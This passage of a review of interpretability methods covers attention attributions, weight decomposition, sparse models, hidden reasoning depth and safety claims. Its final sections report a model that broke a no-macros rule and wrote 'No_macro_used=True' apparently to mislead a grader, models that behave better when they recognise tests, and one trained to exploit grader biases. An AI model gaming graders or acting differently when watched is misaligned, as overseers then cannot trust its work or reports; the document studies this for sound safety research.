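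They also trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and made ten attribution graphs. Explaining 90% of an edge took on average 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model. Closed gates contribute exactly zero, so analysing a graph took several minutes instead of several hours.

For "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse GPT-2 carried 80% of the effect of the "large" features on the output "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. Draye and colleagues regard this as consistent with the antonym result for Haiku. However, the "opposite" features act mainly on the key side in the sparse GPT-2, whereas they act on the query side in Haiku.

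The method makes transcoder graphs and head-level explanations compatible, which Kamath and colleagues had not managed with the original Haiku. However, it explains the retrained model, which may solve a task differently from the original. The method is therefore most useful to a developer willing to deploy the sparse model. The GPT-2 experiments used texts of only 64 tokens, and long documents may need far more connections.

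### Testing a chosen feature

A researcher with a specific hypothesis about a head can test it without any dictionary of features. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, begin with a query and two keys. One key matches the query in the feature of interest, and the other doesn't. In everything else, the two keys are alike. Over many such examples, the researchers calculate

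ΔC = average of qk⁺ᵀ − average of qk⁻ᵀ

where q is the query, k⁺ the matching key and k⁻ the other key. Whatever the two keys share cancels out, so ΔC contains only what the match contributes. A standard matrix decomposition then gives the directions that the head uses for this feature on each side, and how many there are.

Lee and colleagues first tried this method on small attention heads that had to match two known variables. It recovered the right number of directions for both when the head had enough dimensions for them. When they swapped the two variables' values between the keys at two positions, all the attention moved from one position to the other. Swapping random directions had a much smaller effect. When the variables needed more dimensions than the head had, the head stored them in superposition and the method no longer separated them cleanly.

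They then found interpretable directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, for example in heads that pick out the list items in a given category. The method can also show how much of a score the known features leave unexplained. But like a probe, it finds only features the researcher has defined in advance, which may not be the units the model uses.

### One head across many texts

A head's role on one prompt can also be a poor guide to what it does elsewhere. HeadVis shows how a single head behaves across a large collection of texts and gives QK attributions for any pair of tokens. Luger and colleagues used it to re-examine a head that had helped to answer multiple-choice questions. None of the texts on which the head was most active contained such a question. The earlier account was correct for its prompt but much too narrow, because the head seems to have the more general role of finding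 content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat.

Another head in Haiku does at least three unrelated things. It helps to measure the width of a line of text, links the parts of long words, and links the two tokens that make up a year such as 1776. The features in the QK attributions suggested that it does this for all years from 1000 to 1999. Luger and colleagues tried each year in turn and found that the head attends strongly only up to 1986.

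A third head tends to attend between things that don't belong together. It was tested on 185 sentences that each list five cities and say they are all in one country, although one is not. In 98% of cases, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. In the residual stream, a country and its cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head's query and key matrices are applied, the similarity is −0.47. The states therefore contain the information that a city belongs to a country, but reading them would not have revealed that the head uses this information to attend less to that city.

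In a text about a trip to Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". QK attributions pointed to a Zambia feature at the "a", and Luger and colleagues found the earlier head that had written it there after attending to the name of a Zambian charity. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. But many of the other texts on which this head is active don't clearly fit the rule, so they have explained only part of what it does.

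## Decomposing the weights instead of the activations

Explanations of attention based on SAE features still start from the activations, while transcoders and Lorsa replace a layer with a different network. The original model computes with its own weights and nonlinearities. A transcoder has a different form from the MLP it replaces, so even a very accurate one doesn't show what each part of the MLP's weights does.

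Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore decompose the weights themselves. They argue that the mismatch between a model and its transcoders makes it hard to edit the weights with predictable results, or to foresee how the model will behave on unfamiliar kinds of text. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts and learns which few parts are necessary for each input.

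### Splitting a weight matrix

Each part is a rank-one matrix uvᵀ, which reads the input along one direction, v, and writes along one direction, u. Given an input x, it adds (v · x)u to the output. The whole matrix is

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

where Δ is a remainder that makes the sum exact. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

One can split any matrix like this in infinitely many ways. The method looks for a split in which the model can do without most of the parts on any given input. A second network reads the model's activations and gives every part a score g at each token position, known as its causal importance. A score of 1 means that the part has to stay. A score of 0 means that one can remove it, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output. To enforce this meaning, training multiplies each part by

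m = g + (1 − g)r, where r is between 0 and 1

If g is 1, m is 1 whatever the value of r, but if g is 0, m can be anything from 0 to 1. The remainder always has a score of 0. The modified model should predict nearly the same probabilities as the original for every choice of r.

Training can't try every value of r, so it uses some random values and some that an optimiser, the adversary, picks to make the output as wrong as possible. Other loss terms push the scores towards 0, keep the remainder small, and penalise parts that are needed very often. This last penalty encourages the method to separate two unrelated jobs that happen to fit into one part.

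Testing parts in all combinations is stricter than removing all the unneeded ones together. Suppose part A adds 3 to a token's score and part B subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both could count as unneeded under the weaker test. Removing either one alone changes the score by 3, so both count as needed under the stricter test.

An earlier version of the method used only random values. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied that version to a two-layer toy model with an induction head and recovered the expected two-step circuit, with one query part and one key part in each layer. In GPT-2 Small, they found parts whose suppression made the model much less likely to output basketball as Kobe Bryant's sport or golf as Tiger Woods's. But random values mostly test average cases. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the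 adversary, the adversary could later find removals that made the output worse than random.

### Why a mechanism tends to stay whole

Training for sparsity can lead a transcoder to add narrow features that the model doesn't have, as in Olah's example of the repeated input. The removal test discourages this. Take a layer that passes on two numbers unchanged, using one part for each number. On the input (1, 1), it needs both parts. A third part that writes the average of the two numbers to both outputs could handle this input alone, which looks sparser:

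| Parts switched on for the input (1, 1) | Output |
|---|---|
| Both copying parts | 1, 1 |
| Averaging part | 1, 1 |
| Averaging part and first copying part | 2, 1 |

The averaging part can't be the only one needed, because the copying parts would then have to be harmless at any strength, and the last row shows that they aren't. The same reasoning rules out a lookup table with a separate set of weights for every training text. Such a table would reproduce all the outputs with only the right entry switched on, but the other entries would interfere if they were switched on too.

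To check this, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same language model with half, twice and four times the usual number of available parts. The number of parts in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of features transcoders used grew roughly in proportion to their size. When they compared small and large per-layer transcoders, 57% of the small one's features had more than one close match in the large one. For the smallest and largest parameter decompositions, the figure was 2.7%.

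The number of parts is stable, but the parts themselves vary between runs. Across runs with different random seeds, the average similarity between a part's write direction and its closest match was 0.48, compared with 0.81 for ordinary per-layer transcoders. Transcoders trained on the model's final output, as the decomposition is, did slightly worse, at 0.44. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, a part found in one run is a useful unit for describing the model, but we can't call it the model's own unit.

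### Results on a small language model

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. The method decomposed the 28 million parameters outside the embeddings. About 10,000 parts were in use overall, and an average of 205 (2.1%) were needed at each token position. The table shows how well modified versions of the model predict text. The last column shows what share of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

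| Version | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded parts at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with a score above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with a score above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

With only the needed parts, the model predicts text about as well as the original did a tenth of the way through its training. The difference in loss is small, but models improve slowly late in training, so it represents a lot of learning. Bushnaq and colleagues compare this with an SAE on a single layer of GPT-4, for which the corresponding figure was 10%, although the two models are too different for the comparison to be very informative.

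Stronger adversaries also break the decomposition. The next table shows the divergence between the modified model's probabilities and the original's, which is 0 if they are the same:

| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

So there are combinations of supposedly unneeded parts whose removal ruins the output. Some weakness of this kind is unavoidable under superposition. Suppose 100 unused parts each contribute noise of 0.1 to some value, half positive and half negative. The noise cancels, but an adversary that removes only the negative half leaves a total of 5. To limit this, the adversary in these tests has to make the same choices for a whole batch of texts, so it can't exploit the noise in each one separately. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how robust a faithful decomposition should be, but they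 think theirs isn't robust enough.

The comparison with transcoders depends on how one trains the transcoders. Against ones trained in the usual way, to match each MLP's output, the decomposition did less damage to the model's predictions for a given number of active units. This lead disappeared when the transcoders were trained on the model's final output too. But these transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained for. In some runs, each transcoder read the original model's states, and in others it read states that contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The increases in loss for per-layer transcoders were:

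| | Tested on original states | Tested on states with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original states | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on states with errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| Parameter decomposition | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The transcoders trained on states with errors had apparently learned to compensate for one another's errors, which the original MLPs don't do. The decomposition's advantage is therefore consistency, and someone who cares only about accuracy in one setting would do better with a transcoder.

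### Attention parts that span heads

The method treats attention matrices like any others, and a part can cover several heads at once. Each pair of a query part and a key part contributes to a head's score:

contribution = (v_q · xᵢ)(u_q · Ru_k)(v_k · xⱼ)

This is similar to a QK attribution, but uses pieces of the weights instead of SAE features. The matrix R depends on the distance between the two positions, so the formula also shows how a pair's effect changes with distance, which QK attributions largely leave out.

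In the model's second layer, one query part and one key part are active on almost every token and interact most strongly at short distances. Together they make several heads attend to recent tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query part, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all these heads, while removing any other query part had almost no effect. The same query part also pairs with a key part for punctuation and line breaks, which draws attention to those tokens at longer distances.

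Another pair links verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it". This pair helps the model recognise phrases like "it is unusual", but also makes some verbs attend to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence. These examples show that heads share work, but they don't establish attention superposition, a term Bushnaq and colleagues reserve for layers that carry out more such computations than they have heads.

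### Closing a bracket

Given "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 54.7%. To see how, Bushnaq and colleagues again used an adversary to search for the parts needed for this one prediction, then drew an attribution graph of the 158 that remained.

Attention in the second layer brings information about the opening bracket to the "v", partly through a general tendency to attend to recent tokens. This helps trigger a more specific query for an opening delimiter in the third layer. Removing the third layer's attention output at "v" cut the probability of ">" to 2% and raised that of ")" from 8% to 28%, so this layer carries information about which kind of bracket is open. Two MLP parts in the third and fourth layers then promote ">", and removing both lowered its probability to 4.6%.

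Without the adversary, the search found a much neater graph of 14 parts. It gave the right answer when everything else was switched off, but failed completely once the adversary could switch some of the other parts back on. The same thing happened with "The princess lost", which the model continues with "her" 58.6% of the time. With only six parts switched on, this rose to 89.5%, but the adversary then reduced it to less than 0.05%.

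An explanation that outperforms the model is suspicious. The six parts form a real route to "her", but the small graph leaves out routes to other words and whatever limits them. Many methods for finding circuits use the weaker test, and the announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* says these results cast doubt on most of them. Even the full 150-part graph for "her" is incomplete, since the adversary could still lower the probability to 44.3%.

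### An attribution graph is not a computational graph

Bushnaq and colleagues stress that these graphs still don't explain the computation. Each edge is the product of three numbers measured on one prompt: the source's activation, its causal importance, and the slope of the target's activation with respect to the source's. A computational graph would give the rule that turns the inputs into the output.

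Suppose two sources, a and b, and their target all equal 1. The target might compute ab or ReLU(a + b − 1). Both have slope 1 for each source, so their attribution graphs are identical. But if a and b are both 0.5, ab gives 0.25 and ReLU(a + b − 1) gives 0. An attribution graph alone isn't enough to calculate the model's output for a new input, or even for the same one.

Splitting the weights leaves the nonlinearities unchanged, and a neuron may combine the effects of many parts in a complicated way. Early measurements suggest that these interactions are simpler than they could have been, but Bushnaq and colleagues call this evidence far from definitive. In the online discussion of the work, one respondent concedes that the method would also have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if they were all active at every position of every text.

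### Editing a part by hand

A good account of the weights should allow predictable edits. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a part that is active at the start of emoticons such as ":)" and changed its write direction to promote the letter "o", so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. They compared this edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix.

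With ten training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the manual edit on the text near the emoticons but more on text in general. With 947 examples, it had fewer on both. The researchers also picked this task because the model had a few parts used almost only for emoticons. So the edit is good evidence that they understood what this part does, but not yet a reason to prefer editing by hand. A hackathon project, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, combined the two approaches by fine-tuning the same model through selected parts. Results improved when its author used only the one part whose description was only about German.

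### Reading links from the weights

Another way to explain more than a single prompt is to read the fixed links between features from the weights, though superposition makes many of them misleading. Suppose a model stores three features in two dimensions, as directions 120 degrees apart, and a later layer reads each feature along its own direction. Each feature then has a link of 1 to itself and a link of cos 120° = −0.5 to each of the others. The three links of 1 pass each feature to the later layer, while the six links of −0.5 exist only because the features share two dimensions.

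Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied such unwanted links, which they call interference. When they trained two copies of a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, the useful links agreed between the copies but the interference didn't. In a more realistic version, useful links and interference overlapped in size, so ignoring small links would not separate the two. Interference was their main reason for developing attribution graphs, which include only features active on the prompt.

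In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) then found interference in a trained transformer. Their model has one layer and 2.9 million parameters, which they expanded into about 331 million links between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. The strongest direct link from the token "IN" promotes "utions", as if to complete a word. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this link can only make the predictions worse. It does little damage because other paths outweigh it.

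The researchers measured how much each link affects the output probabilities and, for a sample of links, whether removing the link raises or lowers the loss. Removing the 70% of links with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01. But tens of millions of useful links remain, more than the original model has parameters. Turner and colleagues suspect that better features are needed and that better ways of filtering links would not help much. They also expect similar interference between the parts found by parameter decomposition, so using that method would not remove the obstacle to reading a whole model from its weights.

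### Training with sparse weights

A developer could avoid some of this tangle by training a model with few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this with models trained on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, which left about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then pruned the models to the smallest circuit that could do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same prediction loss.

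One circuit determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. An early MLP produces two signals at the opening mark. The first indicates that there is a quotation mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the position and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

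Another circuit closes nested lists by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly, and it did. Predicting this unexpected failure is much stronger evidence for their explanation than reproducing the answers it was built from. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed to close long nested lists correctly.

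*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that in some of these models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. But sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable models. They also have early results from training a sparse model to imitate an existing one layer by layer, though it is again unclear whether the imitation works the same way as the original.

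The more immediate objection is that a readable circuit from a sparse model can still misrepresent that model. Turner and colleagues point to a replication on models trained on simple stories. It confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but it also included a nonsense task that required the model to continue with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to have learned this rule.

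The replication also used sentences like "When Rita was at the store, Leo urged", where the next word should be "her". If the two people are always of opposite sexes, a model can find the right pronoun by matching the first name's sex or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The original model was right 81% of the time when both people were of the same sex, so it must have used the first name. Many of the pruned circuits got nearly all of these same-sex cases wrong. In another circuit, an attention head that attended to the name in the original model attended equally to every word.

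These failures count against the pruning method more than against sparse training. The replication also replaced removed activations with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used their average values, which may give more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues had also checked that removing a circuit from the full model badly hurt the model's performance. That check shows only that the circuit's nodes matter to the full model, where they can still compute something different from what they compute in the circuit.

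## Reasoning that neither states nor graphs show

A pruned circuit can mislead by computing something the model doesn't. An explanation can also be right about everything it includes but leave out the reasoning that determined the answer. Only some of these gaps are visible in the explanation.

### Computation in the error nodes

Error nodes are the visible gaps in an attribution graph, because nobody can trace what caused them. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware, disguising the request with irregular spelling and capital letters. Haiku refused. Features related to refusal were active at the start of the answer, but almost all the nodes on the request were error nodes, so the graph could not show how Haiku deciphered it.

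The transcoder probably failed because the prompt was so unlike its training text. This is a serious weakness, since people often want an explanation when a model responds unexpectedly to an unusual input.

Larger transcoders leave less unexplained, but progress is slow. Zhuo and colleagues varied the number of features per layer, m, and found that

unexplained variance ∝ m^(−0.16)

Each doubling of m removes about 11% of the remainder. At that rate, halving the remainder would take about 76 times as many features, although the experiments covered only a fourfold range. Doubling the number of active features removes about 9% but makes the graphs harder to read.

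*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a linear function of the state predicts a large part of an SAE's error. The rest of the error is harder for SAEs to learn, but it still affects the model's predictions in proportion to its size. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that SAEs trained on a single subject area explained 15–20% more variance than general-purpose ones. However, this approach requires knowing the subject in advance, which is difficult when a request is disguised.

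The reported figures can also make the remainder look much smaller than it is. In many models, a few entries of the residual stream take enormous values at certain tokens, so nearly all the variance lies along one direction. If w is that direction's share of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

share unexplained elsewhere ≈ reported share unexplained / (1 − w)

If the dominant direction holds 99.9% of the variance (w = 0.999), an SAE could miss a third of the rest and still leave only 0.03% of the total unexplained. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found almost the same thing in Qwen-2.5-7B, where their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Removing that direction before training cut this hidden error by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than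 5% in the other models they tested.

A small remainder also doesn't mean that the rest is understood. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types of SAE on artificial data with 3,200 known features. In the simplest test, three of them explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features, and one recovered only 3. The fourth recovered nearly all the features in that test, but only 43% on more realistic data.

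Building the graph from all of the MLP's neurons leaves no remainder and gives a replacement score of 1.0, as Shabalin and Piotrowski point out. But then the reader has to interpret the neurons, which is the problem that transcoders were meant to solve.

### Reasoning by suppression

A model may also give an answer because some feature is off. Suppose a feature receives an input of +3 by default and −4 from another feature. The total is −1, so the feature stays off. An ordinary attribution graph includes only active features, so it has no node for this feature and no edge for the −4 input.

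Lindsey and colleagues found a circuit of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it could find no record of him. This response came from a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Haiku replied "Basketball".

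A graph for "Basketball" can show how features for Jordan and for sports lead to the word. It leaves out the step that allowed Haiku to answer, because the features that would have stopped Haiku from answering are off. Similarly, a state reading may list a "known answer" feature, but it doesn't show that this feature suppresses another one.

The researchers recovered the missing step by comparing the two prompts. They used the question about Batkin to find features that might have been active in the question about Jordan, then traced what inhibited them there. Interventions supported the result. Activating the "known answer" features made Haiku name a seemingly random sport for Batkin, such as chess. Suppressing them in the question about Jordan sometimes produced words like "Hypothetical" instead of an answer.

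The same circuit helps explain a real mistake. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, perhaps because the name was familiar, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline to answer. Still, the account is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku refuse to answer the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions that worked had to be very strong.

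Paired prompts work only if the researcher can guess what the model might otherwise have done. Almost all of the 30 million features in Haiku's transcoder are off on any given prompt, and the main difficulty is knowing which of these silent features matter, not tracing their inputs. *DifFRACT*, for example, traces the sum that enters a feature, which is informative even when it is negative. To find the ones that matter, Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for silent features that would switch on if one other feature were removed, and *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) looks for active features with negative edges into silent ones.

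Studying many prompts at once does not necessarily help. One way to filter out meaningless links between features is to keep only those between features that are often active together. This filter would discard the link between two features when one always suppresses the other, because the two are never active together.

Suppression also affects when models call external tools. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) compared prompts that call for an action with prompts that call only for analysis. The average difference between their states looks like a signal to call a tool. But in the layers where that difference formed, features more active on the analysis prompts contributed nearly twice as much to it as features more active on the action prompts, largely by suppressing tool calls. Switching off five of about 655,000 features raised the rate of tool calls on analysis prompts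 to 25.5%. Someone who read only the states could easily have mistaken the absence of suppression for a decision to call a tool.

### Reasoning across many tokens

An attribution graph explains one output token, while a long answer may contain thousands. Many current models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. To pass a result from one token to the next, the model can write it down and read it back as input, or attention heads can fetch it from the states at earlier positions.

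A model can send a result back to its first layer only by writing it out as a token. Otherwise, a result from layer 20 is available only to layers 21 and above, although a head in layer 20 can read what the first 19 layers produced at earlier positions. If each step of a calculation depends on the one before and takes a full layer, a 36-layer model can complete at most 36 steps before it has to write something down, no matter how many tokens it has processed. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits, whereas the state it came from has thousands of entries.

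Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, quantify this limit. They break the computation into very small operations, such as adding two numbers, and count the steps in the longest chain of operations between points that a person can read. Adding 1,024 numbers counts as ten steps, because one can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. For Gemma 3 27B, the chain has at most 11,662 steps, and only 340 of them depend on the length of the text.

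Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a similar measure and give a rough formula for standard transformers:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d the width of the residual stream, and S the number of tokens. With 36 layers, 4,096 dimensions, and 32,768 tokens, the depth is about 2,900. Doubling the number of tokens adds only 36 to the depth. They found no open model with a written chain of thought whose depth exceeds 17,000.

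These figures give an upper limit on how many steps a model could take without writing, but they don't show how many it takes. *Think Fast* (2026) instead estimates how long a task frontier models can complete without a chain of thought. A low depth doesn't guarantee that the chain of thought is honest or readable. Sheffield and colleagues count the text as readable even if training has made it garbled, so that developers can calculate the depth before training a model.

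### Feeding hidden states back

Some newer designs weaken the limit by reusing hidden states without turning them into text. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a model that runs the same block of layers repeatedly before it produces a token. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, instead feed the final state at one position into the first layer at the next:

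next input = W_H h × σ(W_G e)

The vector h is the final state, and e is the embedding of the token the model has just written. The function σ turns each entry of W_G e into a number between 0 and 1, which scales the corresponding entry of W_H h, so the token determines how much of each entry remains. *T^2MLR* (2026) passes on states from the middle layers in a similar way.

Wang and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models that matched or approached standard models trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and their models often wrote shorter chains of thought. Wang and colleagues point out that feedback doesn't greatly lengthen the whole chain of computation, since a standard model also builds on each token it writes. But with feedback, a full vector travels alongside the token, so the model no longer has to put its intermediate results into words. By Sheffield and colleagues' measure,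 1,000 rounds of feedback in a model with a depth of 3,000 would give a depth of about 3 million.

An attribution graph for one token would have to treat the returning vector as a given input. State readings might explain more, because a logit lens could perhaps translate the vector into words, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest for related designs. Whether such translations work matters a great deal. For example, Google's DiffusionGemma writes by revising a block of text over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that the model's depth is 28.6 times that of a comparable standard model if people can't read the intermediate versions, and 1.1 times if they can.

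Commercial models may be moving in this direction. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*, reported that part of OpenAI's Astra model runs the same layers repeatedly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says Astra's depth is still within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Repeating layers adds steps between tokens, much as extra layers would, but doesn't by itself hide the chain of thought. Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra's chain of thought is substantially less useful for monitoring than that of earlier OpenAI models. They consider greater depth a plausible cause, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether it is.

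### Following a result through a long task

When a model writes out its reasoning, one can trace how earlier tokens influence later ones. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) scores the direct influence of every token on each token written after it, then follows these influences back to the prompt. This can reveal which written steps mattered for the answer, but not what the model computed at each step.

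Longer tasks often involve several calls to a model. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, studied systems that store facts from conversations for later use. One call extracts a fact, another decides whether to keep or overwrite it, and a third uses it to answer a question. If the first call loses the fact, the mistake becomes visible only in the third. Mao and colleagues traced circuits for each type of call and used them to correctly identify which call had failed in 76.2% of cases, compared with 73.1% for a language model that judged the written record.

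A graph can miss work that the model must be doing. The smallest model tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered 34% of the questions correctly, yet switching off the ten main features for extracting facts, or the ten for using them, had no detectable effect. The computation may have happened in the attention patterns, which the method held fixed, or across more features than the test covered. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the measured effect for extraction rose from 0.22 to 0.36 when the researchers switched off 100 features instead of 10.

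### Unexamined layers, positions and prompts

Even a reliable tool misses information if researchers apply it at the wrong position in the text. In the rhyming poem, Haiku's features for the planned word were active only at the line break, so a researcher who read the states at the words on either side would have found no plan. Lindsey and colleagues saw other information stored at line breaks and punctuation marks. For example, features for harmful requests were often active at the line break after the user's message.

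Researchers may also leave out whole layers. The image model in *DifFRACT* has 57 blocks, but the graphs cover only the first 16. Each graph explains a single feature at one layer, position and step of the image's generation. The interventions ran through the complete model, so they can confirm that a feature affects the image, but neither they nor the graphs show what happens to its signal in the last 41 blocks.

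The choice of prompts can matter just as much. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the automated system that graded its answers. One feature representing these biases was active in all 100 short conversations they tested. It was active in only one of the same messages presented without the conversation format, so testing only on plain text would have missed it almost entirely.

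### Labels that are too coarse

A reader can also misunderstand a feature that a tool has correctly found. Ameisen and colleagues had labelled many features as promoting a particular word. To test such labels, they wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". No feature was active on all twelve, so each must have represented something narrower than "say 'during'". Larger transcoders tended to have even narrower features.

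A feature's label can also be too broad, because other features cover some of the cases it describes. For instance, a transcoder may have a feature for US cities that stays off for New York and Los Angeles, which have their own features. Someone who takes the label literally might conclude that the model failed to recognise New York as a US city.

These mistakes don't affect the numbers in a graph, because the edges depend on the features' activations and not on their names. A correctly calculated graph can therefore still be explained wrongly. Even in arithmetic, where Ameisen and colleagues could check a feature against every possible sum, they found errors in their own labels. They had labelled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Nobody can list all the possible inputs for a feature labelled "refusal", so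 similar mistakes there are much harder to catch.

The table compares what the main methods can show about each kind of reasoning. The entries for weight decomposition are the least certain, because the results so far come from small models.

| Reasoning | State readings | Attribution graphs | QK attributions | Weight decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the unexplained remainder | Missed unless a probe targets it | Effects shown, causes missing | Appears as error terms | Covers all the weights, but the parts judged necessary don't fully reproduce the model |
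| By suppression | Silent features missing | Silent features missing unless added by hand | Shows what lowers attention, but not silent features | Can identify the parts that suppress |
| Choosing where to attend | Shows the contents, not the choice | Missing if attention is frozen | Main purpose | Shown, including the effect of distance |
| Within one MLP | Only the result | Replaced by transcoder features | Not covered | Weights split, but neurons still combine the parts |
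| Intermediate steps | May find the results | Cross-layer transcoders may skip them | Only steps that guide attention | Keeps the model's own layers |
| Across many tokens | Each state read separately | One output token per graph | One pair of positions at a time | Same parts throughout, but traced for one prediction at a time |
| Outside the chosen layers, positions or prompts | Missed | Missed | Missed | Covers the chosen weights, but learns from sampled text which parts matter |
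| Finer than the label | Hidden by the label | Edges correct, description too coarse | Same problem with feature labels | Parts need labels too |

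## What state readings and circuit explanations can support in a safety claim

During its training, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its script that read "No_macro_used=True". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, applied a tool that translates states into English. Its output suggested that the model expected a program to grade the script and added the line to mislead it. A safety report could make several claims about graders, and they need very different amounts of evidence:

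| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | The states differ between graded tasks and ordinary use | A reading that works on new texts and doesn't rely on something merely correlated |
| The model uses it | Expecting a grader changes how the model presents its work | An intervention on that information that changes the presentation, and a control that doesn't |
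| This is how the model reached this answer | The model added this line because it expected a grader to look for it | A traced path from the prompt to the line, with interventions on the steps between |
| The model does no reasoning of this kind | The model never adjusts its work to suit a grader | A search of every place where such reasoning could occur, using tools that reliably find known cases |

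Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes a test of whether a version of the model uses such information. Researchers compared the states for "The Assistant is writing code:" with those for sentences that also mentioned a grader. They then pushed the model's states away from a grader direction at every layer. This made the model less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct or declare that it had followed instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell, most with the most specific of the three grader directions they tested.

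This is good evidence that the model uses this state, but it doesn't explain how the model arrives at those habits. When the researchers rewrote the training prompts to look more like ordinary use, the habits became rarer but the measured awareness of a grader fell only modestly, so something else in the prompts must also contribute.

### When a state reading is enough

A monitor has to predict which requests or answers are dangerous, which it can do without anyone knowing how the model processes them. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team makes a similar argument in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team has given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely, partly because SAEs still leave large errors and partly because most methods work poorly on long chains of thought and tool use. It now judges a method by whether it solves a practical problem, and tries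 the simplest methods first.

The main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests had dropped to 0%, but only because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction representing being tested from the model's states, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need to work out how the model recognised a test to do this. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

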